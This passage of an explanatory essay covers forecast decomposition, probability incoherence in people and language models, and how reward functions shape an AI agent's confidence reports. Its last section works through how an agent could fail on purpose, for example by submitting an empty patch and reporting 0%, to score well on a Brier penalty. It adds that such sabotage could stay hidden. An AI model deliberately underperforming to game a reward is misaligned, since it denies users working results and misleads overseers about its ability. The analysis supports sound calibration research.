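The average estimate equals $p$ only when $p$ is 0.5. Misreadings raise estimates of rare events, because there are many non-occurrences to misread, and lower estimates of common ones. For $n$ mutually exclusive events, the separate estimates add up to more than the estimate for the whole group by an average of $(n-1)d$, so the excess grows with the number of events.

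Applying a misreading rate of 10% to the login example shows how much this could matter.

| | True probability | Estimated as a whole | Combined from ten estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps succeed | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| One of ten causes makes the fix fail | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.32 |

Estimates of the whole are nearly right, but the chain gives about a third of the true value, and the listed causes add up to more than 100%. This calculation involves no motive. Averaging repeated answers wouldn't help much, because the misreadings have already shifted the average. But Costello and Watts apply their model only to simple probabilities, so using it for the conditional steps of a chain goes beyond what they claim.

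Costello and Watts's main evidence comes from a prediction about when the errors should cancel. For any two events, probability theory requires that $P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$. Noise biases each of the four estimates, but the biases cancel when the estimates are combined this way. In two experiments, Costello and Watts found that the combined value was very close to zero on average, even though people's individual estimates were biased. If people were relying on unrelated rules of thumb, there would be no reason to expect the biases to cancel.

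The physicians' 164% is harder to explain by noise alone. For four outcomes that cover every case, the model's expected total is $1 + 2d$, so a total of 164% requires $d$ to be 0.32. But no average estimate in the model can be lower than $d$, and the physicians gave death in hospital only 14%. Even the lower end of the total's 95% confidence interval, 134%, requires a $d$ of 0.17, which is still above 14%. A single rate of random error therefore fits these answers badly, and attention to the named outcome probably contributed.

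Naming an event's components doesn't always raise its judged probability, which is a problem for support theory. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes a 2004 experiment by Steven Sloman and colleagues in which people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from disease. The proposed explanation is that people focus on the components listed, so unusual, weakly supported ones lower the estimate, while typical ones change it little because people would have thought of them anyway. Naming components usually raises the estimate, though. Karmarkar (2022) cites research on financial audits, product failures and trial verdicts in which listing an outcome's causes made it seem more likely.

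### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued that forecasts made by multiplying the probabilities of separate stages can mislead, an error he called the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the prediction-market estimate was 74%.

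Yudkowsky's first premise is that people multiply the wrong numbers. The estimate for stage five should assume that Trump has already got through the first four stages, but a forecaster tends to picture the world as it looks today. Yudkowsky argues that even someone who knows the rule will adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes people's estimates less than experiencing one. The election experiment by Zhao and colleagues found this kind of gap between supposing that something is true and learning that it is.

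Yudkowsky's second premise is that people treat stages as necessary when there are ways around them. For instance, an agent might fix the login bug without reproducing it, in which case the probability of reproducing the bug shouldn't be multiplied in with the others. He didn't think this error was critical to Silver's forecast.

Finally, he argues that because people prefer middling probabilities, a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable. To reach the market's 74%, a forecaster would need about 90% for one of the last two stages and 80% for the other. Those figures sound rash to anyone who has read about overconfidence, but modest figures for every stage multiply into a very confident forecast that the event won't happen. A sceptic who wants a low number also has a reason to keep adding stages.

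The Trump case is weaker evidence than it appears, because events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty. The comparison of 25% with 74% is stronger evidence because it tests the later inputs, but the market prices also reflected months of news besides the results of the first four stages. Replacing Silver's 25% with 74% would raise his overall forecast only from 1.6% to 4.6%, since most of the reduction came from the first four stages.

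The obvious reply is that if the stages are necessary and sufficient and the conditional estimates are right, their product is right, however long the list. Any mistake is in the inputs, and a critic should be able to identify it. Jeff Kaufman made roughly this reply after Yudkowsky called his estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman said that his figures were conditional and that he had considered other routes to success and found them much less likely. He wanted more examples of how the method had performed before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter on Yudkowsky's piece quoted from Kaufman's Facebook thread, where someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting effort, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

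Another commenter explained why careful conditioning might still fail. By Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3% chance of being frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make the later steps more likely. Carrying that adjustment through some 30 estimates is daunting. This seems the best argument for Yudkowsky's warning, because it gives a reason to expect the final estimate to be too low even if the arithmetic is valid.

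The same person's forecast can change a lot depending on how they split the question into parts. In *How Not To Predict The Future* (2024), Molly Hickman describes estimating the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. She got 16.1% using six stages from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and 1.7% using a colleague's four conditions (motive, means, opportunity, and all three coming together). Both lists seemed plausible to her, and both estimates were for the same kind of outcome.

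Carlsmith's own figures had a similar problem. He had given the catastrophe a 5% chance by 2070, and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe if such systems were built. When he imagined facing such a system, he didn't expect to feel that confident, and he concluded that 5% had been too low. Calculating the conditional estimates that an overall probability implies is a useful check, though it still relies on the forecaster's imagination, which may have caused the original error.

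Hickman also made the opposite error with a list of alternatives. In September 2022 she estimated the chance that Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed ways he might leave the post, such as death, removal, retirement or a change of title, and calculated the chance that none would happen. She got 72%, while the combined forecast of other participants was 94%. She later described her forecast as a bad call. It was easy to keep inventing ways for Xi to leave whose probabilities were hard to judge.

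Small differences in the estimate for each part can produce that gap. With ten independent ways for Xi to leave, a probability of 0.6% for each gives a 94% chance that he stays, and 3.2% for each gives 72%. Few people can reliably distinguish 0.6% from 3.2%. Hickman had also treated the possibilities as independent, although Xi couldn't both retire and be deposed. She advises trying several decompositions, averaging them with more weight on the sensible ones, and checking the result against intuition.

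### What itemising does to people's forecasts

Much of the research on breaking tasks into parts is about estimates of how long the tasks will take. People often underestimate this even when they know that similar tasks took longer, which is called the planning fallacy. According to *Backward planning*, the fallacy appears in personal, academic and work-related tasks. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans suggested in 2004 that it occurs because people overlook some of the steps. They asked participants how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Hadjichristidis and colleagues report that those who first listed the people they were buying for gave longer estimates. In *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, Moher summarises the same research as showing that unpacking a task, or listing its parts, reduces the planning fallacy.

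If people start out too optimistic about how long tasks will take, anything that lengthens their estimates will tend to make those estimates more accurate, even if it doesn't make them better informed. To help people tell slow tasks from quick ones, itemising would have to lengthen the estimates for slow tasks more.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that the effect depends on which parts the question lists. They asked 152 students how many minutes they would need to format a short document.

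| Wording of the question | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Whole task only | 8.5 minutes |
| Mentions adding italics and boldface | 6.2 minutes |
| Mentions adding special phonetic characters | 12.7 minutes |

All three groups saw the same document. Mentioning the quick part significantly lowered the estimate compared with the plain question. Mentioning the slow part gave the highest average, which after correction for multiple comparisons differed significantly from the quick-part average but not from the plain-question average. In a second experiment, students estimated how long they would need to prepare for a date. The adjusted average was 74 minutes when the question named an unusual early step (taking off jogging clothes), 58 minutes for the plain question, and 49 minutes when it named an unusual late step (putting on the chosen outfit). The researchers found no significant effect when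 the question named steps students would have thought of anyway, such as taking a shower.

Other results are also mixed. In an online survey by Huang (2021), unpacking a to-do list did not reduce the planning fallacy. In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reported that unpacking lengthened time estimates only under *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance rather than missing knowledge. A programmer who asks an agent to itemise a bug fix therefore can't assume which way the estimate will move. Listing a variable rename may affect it differently from listing a database migration.

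Durations also combine differently from probabilities, because the times for subtasks add up while the chances of necessary steps multiply. Forgetting a step makes the total time too short or the estimated chance of success too high, and remembering it corrects either forecast. But only the estimated chance of success keeps shrinking toward zero as someone adds steps and rates each one a little too low.

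There is less evidence on whether decomposition makes forecasts more accurate. niplav (2024) quotes a 2006 review by Michael Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with a control group's forecasts of the whole. Two studies that did favoured decomposition. In one, people predicted a series of figures more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. In the other, people did better when they estimated the effects of several special events one at a time. According to the review, decomposition can also reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar or harder to judge than the whole, or if making so many judgments tires the forecaster.

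These successes are weak evidence about chains of success probabilities. If a forecaster overestimates the seasonal pattern in sales, the error affects one term in a sum, and past sales figures help to correct it. Someone multiplying ten conditional probabilities for a new task has no past figures to check them against, and a bias shared by the estimates compounds with every step. niplav makes a similar objection and proposes a direct test in which four forecasters would make about 70 forecasts in under six hours, randomly using decomposition or a control method. The only test niplav ran was on a language model.

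### Splitting a forecast and updating one

Decomposition is easy to confuse with updating, because both involve estimates for parts of a task. In decomposition, the agent estimates the parts using what it knows at one moment, whereas updating means revising its estimates after doing some of the work and learning from it.

In both examples, a coherent agent's estimate should rise as steps succeed, and this doesn't contradict its original forecast. In the first, where every step has a 0.95 chance of success, the estimate should start at 0.60 and rise to 0.95⁵, or 0.77, after five successful steps and 0.95 after nine, because fewer steps remain. In the example with a shared cause, it should rise faster, from 0.55 at the start to 0.91 after five successes, because those successes are also evidence that the agent understands the service.

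Averaged over many attempts, a coherent agent's estimates should not rise or fall as it works. The 0.60 at the start already allows for attempts that break down early, so falls in those attempts should balance rises in the others. If an agent's average estimate climbs across all its attempts, including the failures, then either the first estimates were too low or the later ones are too high. The Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident at the start and became more so as they worked, so their later estimates were too high.

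An experiment on decomposition therefore has to ask for the whole and the parts at the same point, with the same information. If researchers compare a forecast made before the work with step estimates collected along the way, the step estimates can draw on evidence that wasn't available for the forecast. An agent that is asked at the outset to suppose that five steps have succeeded can also give a different estimate from one it would give after five actual successes. A perfectly coherent agent would give the same answer in both cases, but the students in the election experiment didn't.

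## What splitting a forecast does to AI systems' estimates

Language models give more extreme forecasts, but not lower ones on average, when a prompt tells them to split a forecast into parts. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested this on events in the world, not on the models' own tasks. They used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench and four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions included whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024 and whether four SpaceX Starship launches would reach space that year. The outcomes became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

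Each model answered every question under 38 prompts. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and the other 37 added or changed an instruction. Three of them told the model to split the forecast. The event prompt asked for the key events behind the outcome, a probability for each, and a final forecast that accounted for how probabilities compound. The time prompt did the same with the periods leading up to the deadline. The third prompt asked for a Fermi estimate, in which the model breaks the question into components, estimates each and combines the results. The split and unsplit forecasts drew on the same information because the question didn't change between prompts.

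| Prompt | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – |
| Split into events | 46.0% | 16.7 points | +0.007 |
| Split into time periods | 43.7% | 16.2 points | −0.008 |
| Fermi estimate | 45.6% | 17.2 points | +0.008 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 43.5% | 17.2 points | −0.011 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

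With the three splitting prompts, the average forecast stayed within two points of the control, while the average distance from 50% grew by about three or four points. The forecasts must therefore have spread out in both directions. None of the three changes in Brier score was statistically significant. A rough 95% interval extends about 0.011 either side of each change, so the experiment could have missed a small gain or loss in accuracy.

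Errors in the parts could cancel over a mixed set of questions, which may explain why the average didn't fall. They tend to make a forecast too low when a long chain of steps must all succeed, as with the four launches, and too high when the event could happen at many different times, as with a bankruptcy in any week before the deadline. The prompts also left the arithmetic to the model, which could list several probabilities and then state a final number that wasn't their product.

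Something other than splitting may have made the forecasts more extreme. Asking the model to reason step by step, without telling it to split anything, increased the distance from 50% as much as the Fermi prompt did. A prompt that only called the model a highly accurate "superforecaster" came close, at 17.1 points.

### Two prompts that made forecasts worse

The Bayesian prompt instructed the model to start with a prior probability, based on history or general knowledge, and to revise it after each new piece of information. It produced the most extreme forecasts of all 38 prompts and significantly worse Brier scores. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it. The models may instead have counted the same evidence more than once. If a model lists three signs of the same economic slowdown and revises its forecast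 after each as though they were independent, the forecast will become too extreme. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

In a second study on the same questions, the researchers added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tried a prompt written by experienced forecasters. With this prompt, the models give the odds of an event, list two or three related statements, give new odds supposing that each statement is true, and then give overall odds. The prompt raised the Brier score by 0.023. The increase was significant in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models, but not in a simpler test after correction for multiple comparisons.

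The design of that prompt may be part of the problem, because the odds it elicits aren't enough to determine an overall estimate. Suppose the coding agent gives its fix a 90% chance of working if the login error is in the configuration file. An overall estimate also requires the chance that the error is there and the chance of success if it isn't, but the agent isn't asked for either. If those are 30% and 40%, the overall estimate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 55%. A model that considers favourable conditions but doesn't discount them enough will overestimate its chances. The average forecast under this prompt was 50%, while individual models averaged 41.5% to 44.8% across all the prompts in the study. This difference fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

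### Probabilities that don't add up

Language models' estimates for a whole question often conflict with their estimates for its parts, and researchers have measured by how much. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society. For each pair, the models estimated the probability of each event alone and of combinations such as both or either. The researchers then added and subtracted these estimates in ways that should give zero. For example,

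$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

The totals were further from zero when a formula added more terms than it subtracted. Costello and Watts's noise model predicts the same pattern, and people's estimates show it too. Larger AI models deviated less, but none gave fully coherent estimates.

Zhu and Griffiths favour a different explanation, in which a forecaster imagines a number of cases and blends the result with a prior belief centred on 50%. If $\theta$ is the forecaster's underlying probability, $N$ the number of imagined cases and $\beta$ the strength of the prior, the average estimate is

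$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With eight cases and a $\beta$ of 1, this is $0.8\theta + 0.1$, the same as Costello and Watts's formula with a misreading rate of 10%. Both accounts therefore give a product of 0.22 instead of 0.60 for the ten-step bug fix. The combined estimate can end up further from 50% even though the estimate for each part moves closer to it.

One possible remedy is to make a model's forecasts agree with one another. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters built on eight models against ten rules of probability, including the chain rule for three events. They measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For instance, if a model gives both main US parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a bettor can make money whoever wins.

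More consistent forecasters were also more accurate. For some consistency rules, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score exceeded 0.9. But this compares different forecasters, and a more capable model may be both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted each answer to agree with its answers to related questions, it became more consistent on the rules it was adjusted for but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

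In the election example, suppose exactly one of the two parties will win, and the model lowers both forecasts from 60% to 50%. The squared errors for the two questions then add up to 0.50 instead of 0.52, whoever wins, but the error on the winning party rises from 0.16 to 0.25. Making the forecasts consistent guarantees a lower total error over the related questions, but the error on the question someone actually asked can still rise. A programmer who makes the agent's whole-task estimate match its step estimates may therefore make that estimate less accurate.

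### What newer models do with several estimates

Recent models seem to be more coherent. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a 2026 comparison in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke a rule of probability, against 58.5% of people's.

Jhang's own experiments tested whether small changes in how a prompt asks for probabilities still matter. In one, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings read a short description of a person and estimated the probability of two statements about that person, of both being true, and of at least one being true. They answered either in separate conversations or all at once. The probability that both statements are true can't exceed that of the less likely one. Relative to their estimate for the less likely statement, the models' estimates for "both" were 2.3 to 3.4 points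 higher when they answered separately than when they answered together. All the differences were below the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. They also don't show that seeing the related statements together corrected an error, because separate conversations add random variation of their own.

Even differences of two or three percentage points would matter in a long chain if they all went in the same direction. A comparison of whole and split estimates therefore needs to hold constant whether the model gives the step estimates in one reply or in ten.

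Jhang also compared asking for one estimate with asking for five, each weighted by how likely the model thought it was. Asking for five didn't reliably reduce bias. Of 45 tests planned in advance, which covered this and other comparisons, only one found an effect clearly larger than the threshold, and it was an increase in error. After learning that an event had happened, gpt-oss-120b should have given it a probability of 100%, but it missed by 10.7 points more with five estimates than with one. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same error was 4.2 points smaller with five.

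A follow-up experiment separated the effect of asking the model for weights from the effect of using them. Asking the model to attach weights to its estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points. Averaging the same estimates with or without their weights made a difference of less than 0.1 points. Nearly all the added error therefore came from what the request led the model to write. The same could be true of decomposition, because a prompt that asks for ten step probabilities changes the text that precedes the final number. Even if the arithmetic is right, the step probabilities may differ from those the model would have given otherwise.

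Splitting did help on problems that stated a base rate and the reliability of some evidence. In a pilot with four such stories, GPT-4o-mini's direct answers missed the correct probability by 10.9 points on average. The average error fell to 6.4 points when the prompt focused the model on updating the probability, but rose to 19.3 points when the model gave five estimates. Four stories are too few to rely on, but in a later, larger experiment, a short breakdown of the arithmetic also helped, bringing errors close to zero. The same kind of calculation made forecasts worse for Schoenegger and colleagues, probably because forecasters have to invent the numbers that the stories supplied. An agent estimating the steps of a new bug fix also has to invent them.

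### Choosing the parts

A model that splits a question also has to choose the parts, and it may not identify the ones its forecast depends on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) define a crux as a factual question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They asked models to name the cruxes before forecasting. They then generated many forecasts of the same event, compared them in pairs and recorded the facts on which each pair differed.

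The main test used 59 games from an American college basketball tournament. Before naming any cruxes, the model read all the scouting reports that its forecasts would later draw on. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux it named was whether free throws would be decisive. One that its forecasts actually disagreed about was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

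The researchers pooled the named and observed cruxes and grouped those with the same meaning. For basketball, an average of 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes of both kinds, compared with 39.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so the named cruxes matched the observed ones less often than chance. On 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. The basketball result is cleaner because, on the Metaculus questions, the model that named the cruxes was given only the question, while the forecasts also used web searches. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the basketball gap by about a third.

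Most of the models were small, and the method counts every crux equally, however much it would move the forecast. A fact can also matter without being a crux in this sense. If every forecast rests on the same wrong assumption about an airline's cash reserves, a subquestion on cash could correct them all, even though they don't disagree about it. The result suggests that the parts a model chooses are a poor guide to what drives its overall estimate, though they may still be useful. It also suggests that an agent's list of ten steps may leave out the one where its attempts usually diverge.

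Reber and colleagues also describe *CruxBench* (2026), which scores the facts a model names by how much learning them moves a prediction market. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits of information, not much above the 0.007 scored by a baseline that picked a moment at random.

### Subquestions with their own research

One forecasting system did better with subquestions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a particular drug by the end of the year. For 500 of these, an agent wrote three to five subquestions meant to inform the main forecast. GPT-5 researched each subquestion on the web and forecast its answer. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast using this material and the research on the main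 question.

| | Without subquestions | With subquestions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Separation of events that happened from those that didn't (higher is better) | 0.091 | 0.083 |

The evidence for this improvement is borderline, although the paper calls it significant. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 500 questions at random, the version with subquestions did better in 94.4% of the samples, just short of the usual 95% threshold.

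All of the gain came from calibration. The last two rows, which are the first two terms of the Brier score formula, show that the forecasts with subquestions were slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. A user with a record of past forecasts might have gotten much of the same benefit by adjusting the numbers, as the programmer did by subtracting 20 points. Such a correction could have helped because the models tested on the full set gave average forecasts between 37% and 42%, while only 29% of the events happened.

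The experiment also can't show that splitting caused the gain, because the forecasts with subquestions drew on several more rounds of research, done two days later, when there was more news to find. Separating these effects would have required a comparison in which the system spent the same extra effort, on the same day, researching the main question as a whole. Bosse and colleagues presented the result as evidence that additional effort improves forecasts on their questions, and it supports that claim better than any claim about splitting.

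The results from Schoenegger and colleagues suggest the same thing, since splitting without new research produced no significant improvement. Their event and Fermi prompts probably didn't produce a gain as large as 0.009, although their time prompt might have. But they tested older models, which did all the splitting within a single reply, so the two studies differ in more than whether the models did new research.

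The system also didn't multiply any estimates. It used its subquestions as background for a final judgment, and they weren't steps that all had to succeed, so even a clear gain wouldn't show that multiplying step estimates gives an accurate probability.

### From events to a model's own tasks

None of these experiments compared a model's estimate of its chance of completing a task with the product of its estimates for the steps. Results from forecasts of events may not carry over to a model's estimates of its own success, for several reasons.

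Questions about events take different forms, so the errors from splitting them cancel over a mixed set. Completing a task nearly always depends on every necessary step succeeding, so the errors would all lower the estimate. Because most models start out overconfident about their own work, the lower estimate could look better without reflecting better information.

A step's chance of success also depends on the prompt the agent has when it reaches that step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired unrelated maths problems and measured how often models solved them, not how likely the models thought they were to succeed. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem in 36.2% of cases when the prompt contained nothing about the first, and in 57.2% when it included their answer to the first. The prompts also differed in their instructions,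 so the cause is unclear. Still, an agent can't give a correct probability for step 2 alone unless it knows what its prompt will contain when it gets there.

Retries make the product even harder to interpret. Suppose a task has two independent steps, and each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success.

| What the agent may do | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| Try each step once | 25% |
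| Start again from the beginning, up to four full attempts | 68% |
| Keep a finished step and try each step up to four times | 88% |

Liu and colleagues prove that, for independent attempts like these, keeping finished work always beats starting again. A coding agent can usually keep its work, run the tests and try again. If it estimates the chance that each step works the first time, multiplying those estimates will give a far too low chance of overall success, even if each estimate is right. The model in a forecasting experiment doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't influence the event it forecasts.

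When an AI system forecasts its own success, splitting the forecast can change the outcome as well as the estimate. An agent that lists ten steps before fixing a bug has made a plan, and may fix more bugs because of it. Its overconfidence would then fall even if it stated the same probability as before. This doesn't apply to a forecast of whether a company will go bankrupt, because listing the days before the deadline doesn't make bankruptcy more likely.

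## What each kind of reward does to an honest report

Suppose the coding agent knows it has a 60% chance of fixing the login bug. Whether reporting 60% also earns it the most on average depends on what the reward is for. For each kind of reward, algebra gives the agent's best report, assuming that the agent knows its chance of success and maximises its expected reward. Real models may do neither, so the results show which way a reward should move an estimate, but not how far it will move a particular model's.

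### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Let $p$ be the agent's true chance of success and $r$ the chance it reports. Its expected Brier score, which it wants to keep low, is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and $(r-p)^2$ is zero only when $r = p$. So the honest report is the single best one, which makes the score strictly proper.

A linear penalty, equal to the plain distance between the report and the outcome, may look just as fair. Its expected value is

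$$p(1-r) + (1-p)r = p + (1-2p)r$$

This is a straight line in $r$, so the best report is 100% if $p$ is above a half and 0% if it is below. The agent with a 60% chance expects to lose 0.48 if it reports honestly and 0.40 if it reports 100%.

The logarithmic score gives a penalty of $-\ln r$ after a success and $-\ln(1-r)$ after a failure. It is also strictly proper, but its penalty has no upper limit, and an agent that reports 0% and then succeeds receives an infinite penalty. Under the Brier score, misreporting adds only $(r-p)^2$ to the expected penalty. Exaggerating by 20 points adds 0.04 and by 5 points adds 0.0025, so even a small benefit from reporting a higher number can outweigh the penalty for a small exaggeration.

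### Failing on purpose

If only accuracy is rewarded, an agent with a 60% chance of success that reports 60% has an expected Brier loss of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. It could instead submit an empty patch, report 0% and have a loss of zero. This works only if the agent can guarantee failure and nothing else, such as a fee for each working fix, rewards success. Guaranteeing success and reporting 100% would score just as well, but it is usually much harder.

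The same reward can discourage ordinary effort, because the expected loss, $p(1-p)$, is largest when $p$ is 0.5. If hard work raises the agent's chance of success from 40% to 50%, its expected loss rises from 0.24 to 0.25. Raising the chance from 60% to 70% lowers the loss from 0.24 to 0.21. An agent that can choose its tasks would also do best by picking the most predictable ones, including those it is sure to fail.

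Economists have the same problem when they pay people to judge their own performance. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, describe a test taker who doesn't know which answer is right but is sure that one is wrong. If the payment for judging the answer is large enough, the test taker can earn more by choosing the wrong answer and confidently reporting that it is wrong. Pęski and Stewart find a similar loophole in a 2007 experiment by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund, in which people did arithmetic in groups of four and earned a bonus for guessing their own rank correctly. In one round, only the top scorer earned anything for the arithmetic, so someone with little hope of winning could do badly on purpose and guess last place.

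### Rewarding success alone

Now suppose the agent earns 1 for a working fix and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is $p$ whether it reports 0%, 60% or 100%, so this reward neither penalizes an honest estimate nor encourages one.

A success reward therefore gives the model no reason to exaggerate. If a model becomes overconfident after training with only this reward, something else must be contributing, such as a more assertive writing style that also affects the numbers it states. The reward does affect whether the model guesses. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer earns nothing, just like an admission of ignorance, so guessing is never worse than declining.

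### Rewarding success and accuracy together

Adding a success reward to an accuracy reward can remove the benefit of failing on purpose. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a training reward equal to 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. An honest agent's expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

The expected reward for an honest report rises with $p$. The agent with a 60% chance expects 0.36 if it tries and reports honestly, compared with 0 if it fails on purpose and reports 0%. Any other report $r$ has an expected reward of $p^2 - (r-p)^2$, so the honest report still has the highest expected reward.

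The result depends on the balance between the two parts. The table shows how much an honest agent expects to earn under each of four rewards. An agent that fails on purpose and reports 0% earns 0 under all four, so a negative number means that an agent earns more by failing on purpose than by trying and reporting honestly.

| True chance of success | Brier penalty only | Success minus Brier | Success minus twice Brier | Success minus logarithmic penalty |
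|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, calculated how likely success must be for an agent to earn more reward by trying than by failing on purpose. The threshold is 50% with a doubled Brier penalty and about 65% with the logarithmic penalty, so an agent would fail on purpose only at the harder tasks. Tan and colleagues point out that overall accuracy could still rise during training, which would make the sabotage hard to notice. When they trained models with only a Brier or logarithmic penalty, accuracy fell almost to zero.

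With the logarithmic penalty, an honest agent's expected reward falls as its chance of success rises from zero to 27%, and increases after that. An agent at 50% would therefore gain by getting slightly better, but it would gain more by failing completely. Below 27%, even getting slightly worse raises an agent's expected reward. Since training usually changes a model in small steps, a model that starts out weak at a task seems more likely to drift into failing it.

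Damani and colleagues also derived that the success reward must be at least as large as the penalty after a success minus the penalty after a failure, for every possible report. For the Brier score this difference is $(1-r)^2 - r^2 = 1 - 2r$, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score it is $\ln\frac{1-r}{r}$, which grows without limit as $r$ approaches zero, so no finite success reward is enough. Limiting the reports an agent may give solves this. Tan and colleagues consider a range from 1/203 to 202/203, or roughly 0.5% to 99.5%, for which a success reward of $\ln 202$, about 5.3, is enough.

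They also give a test for any reward that pays $f(c)$ for a correct answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. The reward gives no advantage to dishonest reports or deliberate failure if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

The first condition ensures that no report beats the honest one. The second requires a correct answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one when both are given with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues' reward just meets this requirement, because both answers earn 0. Doubling the Brier penalty would violate it, since the correct answer would earn −1 and the wrong one 0.

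The combined reward can also be interpreted as a series of bets. Suppose a right answer on a quiz earns 1, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, and declining earns nothing. Answering then earns a positive reward on average only if the chance of being right is above the threshold $t$. Tan and colleagues show that averaging such quizzes over many thresholds produces a reward under which no report does better than the honest one. Damani and colleagues' reward is the average that gives each threshold a weight of $2(1-t)$. The agent in effect accepts every bet with a threshold below its stated confidence. If it has a 60% chance of being right but reports 80%, it also accepts bets with thresholds between 60% and 80%, which lose on average. If it reports 40%, it declines bets with thresholds between 40% and 60%, which would have earned a positive reward on average.

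The proof doesn't show that an agent will try hard at difficult tasks. Raising a 5% chance of success to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward when only success counts, but 0.0075 under the combined reward. If the extra work uses time or computing worth 0.02 in reward, it is worth doing only when success alone counts. The combined reward gives a larger incentive to improve on easy tasks, where raising a 90% chance to 95% adds 0.0925 instead of 0.05.

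Rewards that make honesty optimal can still penalize overestimates and underestimates differently. One of Tan and colleagues' examples gives $c$ for a correct answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. If an agent has a 60% chance of being correct, reporting 80% lowers its expected reward by 0.077, while reporting 40% lowers it by 0.038. Under the Brier score, either report lowers it by 0.04. An ideal agent would report 60% under both rewards, but an imperfectly trained model's estimates might settle too low under the first. An estimate that is slightly off in one direction therefore isn't evidence that the reward favoured dishonesty.

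### Which questions leave the work unchanged

Whether paying for an accurate report distorts the work also depends on the question asked. Pęski and Stewart asked when a researcher can pay someone to answer truthfully about a choice without giving them a reason to choose differently. Their basic answer is that the question should correspond to what the person earns from the task. If each correct answer earns a fixed amount, the chance of being right is the expected earnings divided by that amount, so the same choice maximises both. A lottery payment that experimenters often use with people also leaves the best choice unchanged, because the expected payment is proportional to $1 + p^2$ and so rises with the chance of success, $p$, as Damani and colleagues' reward does.

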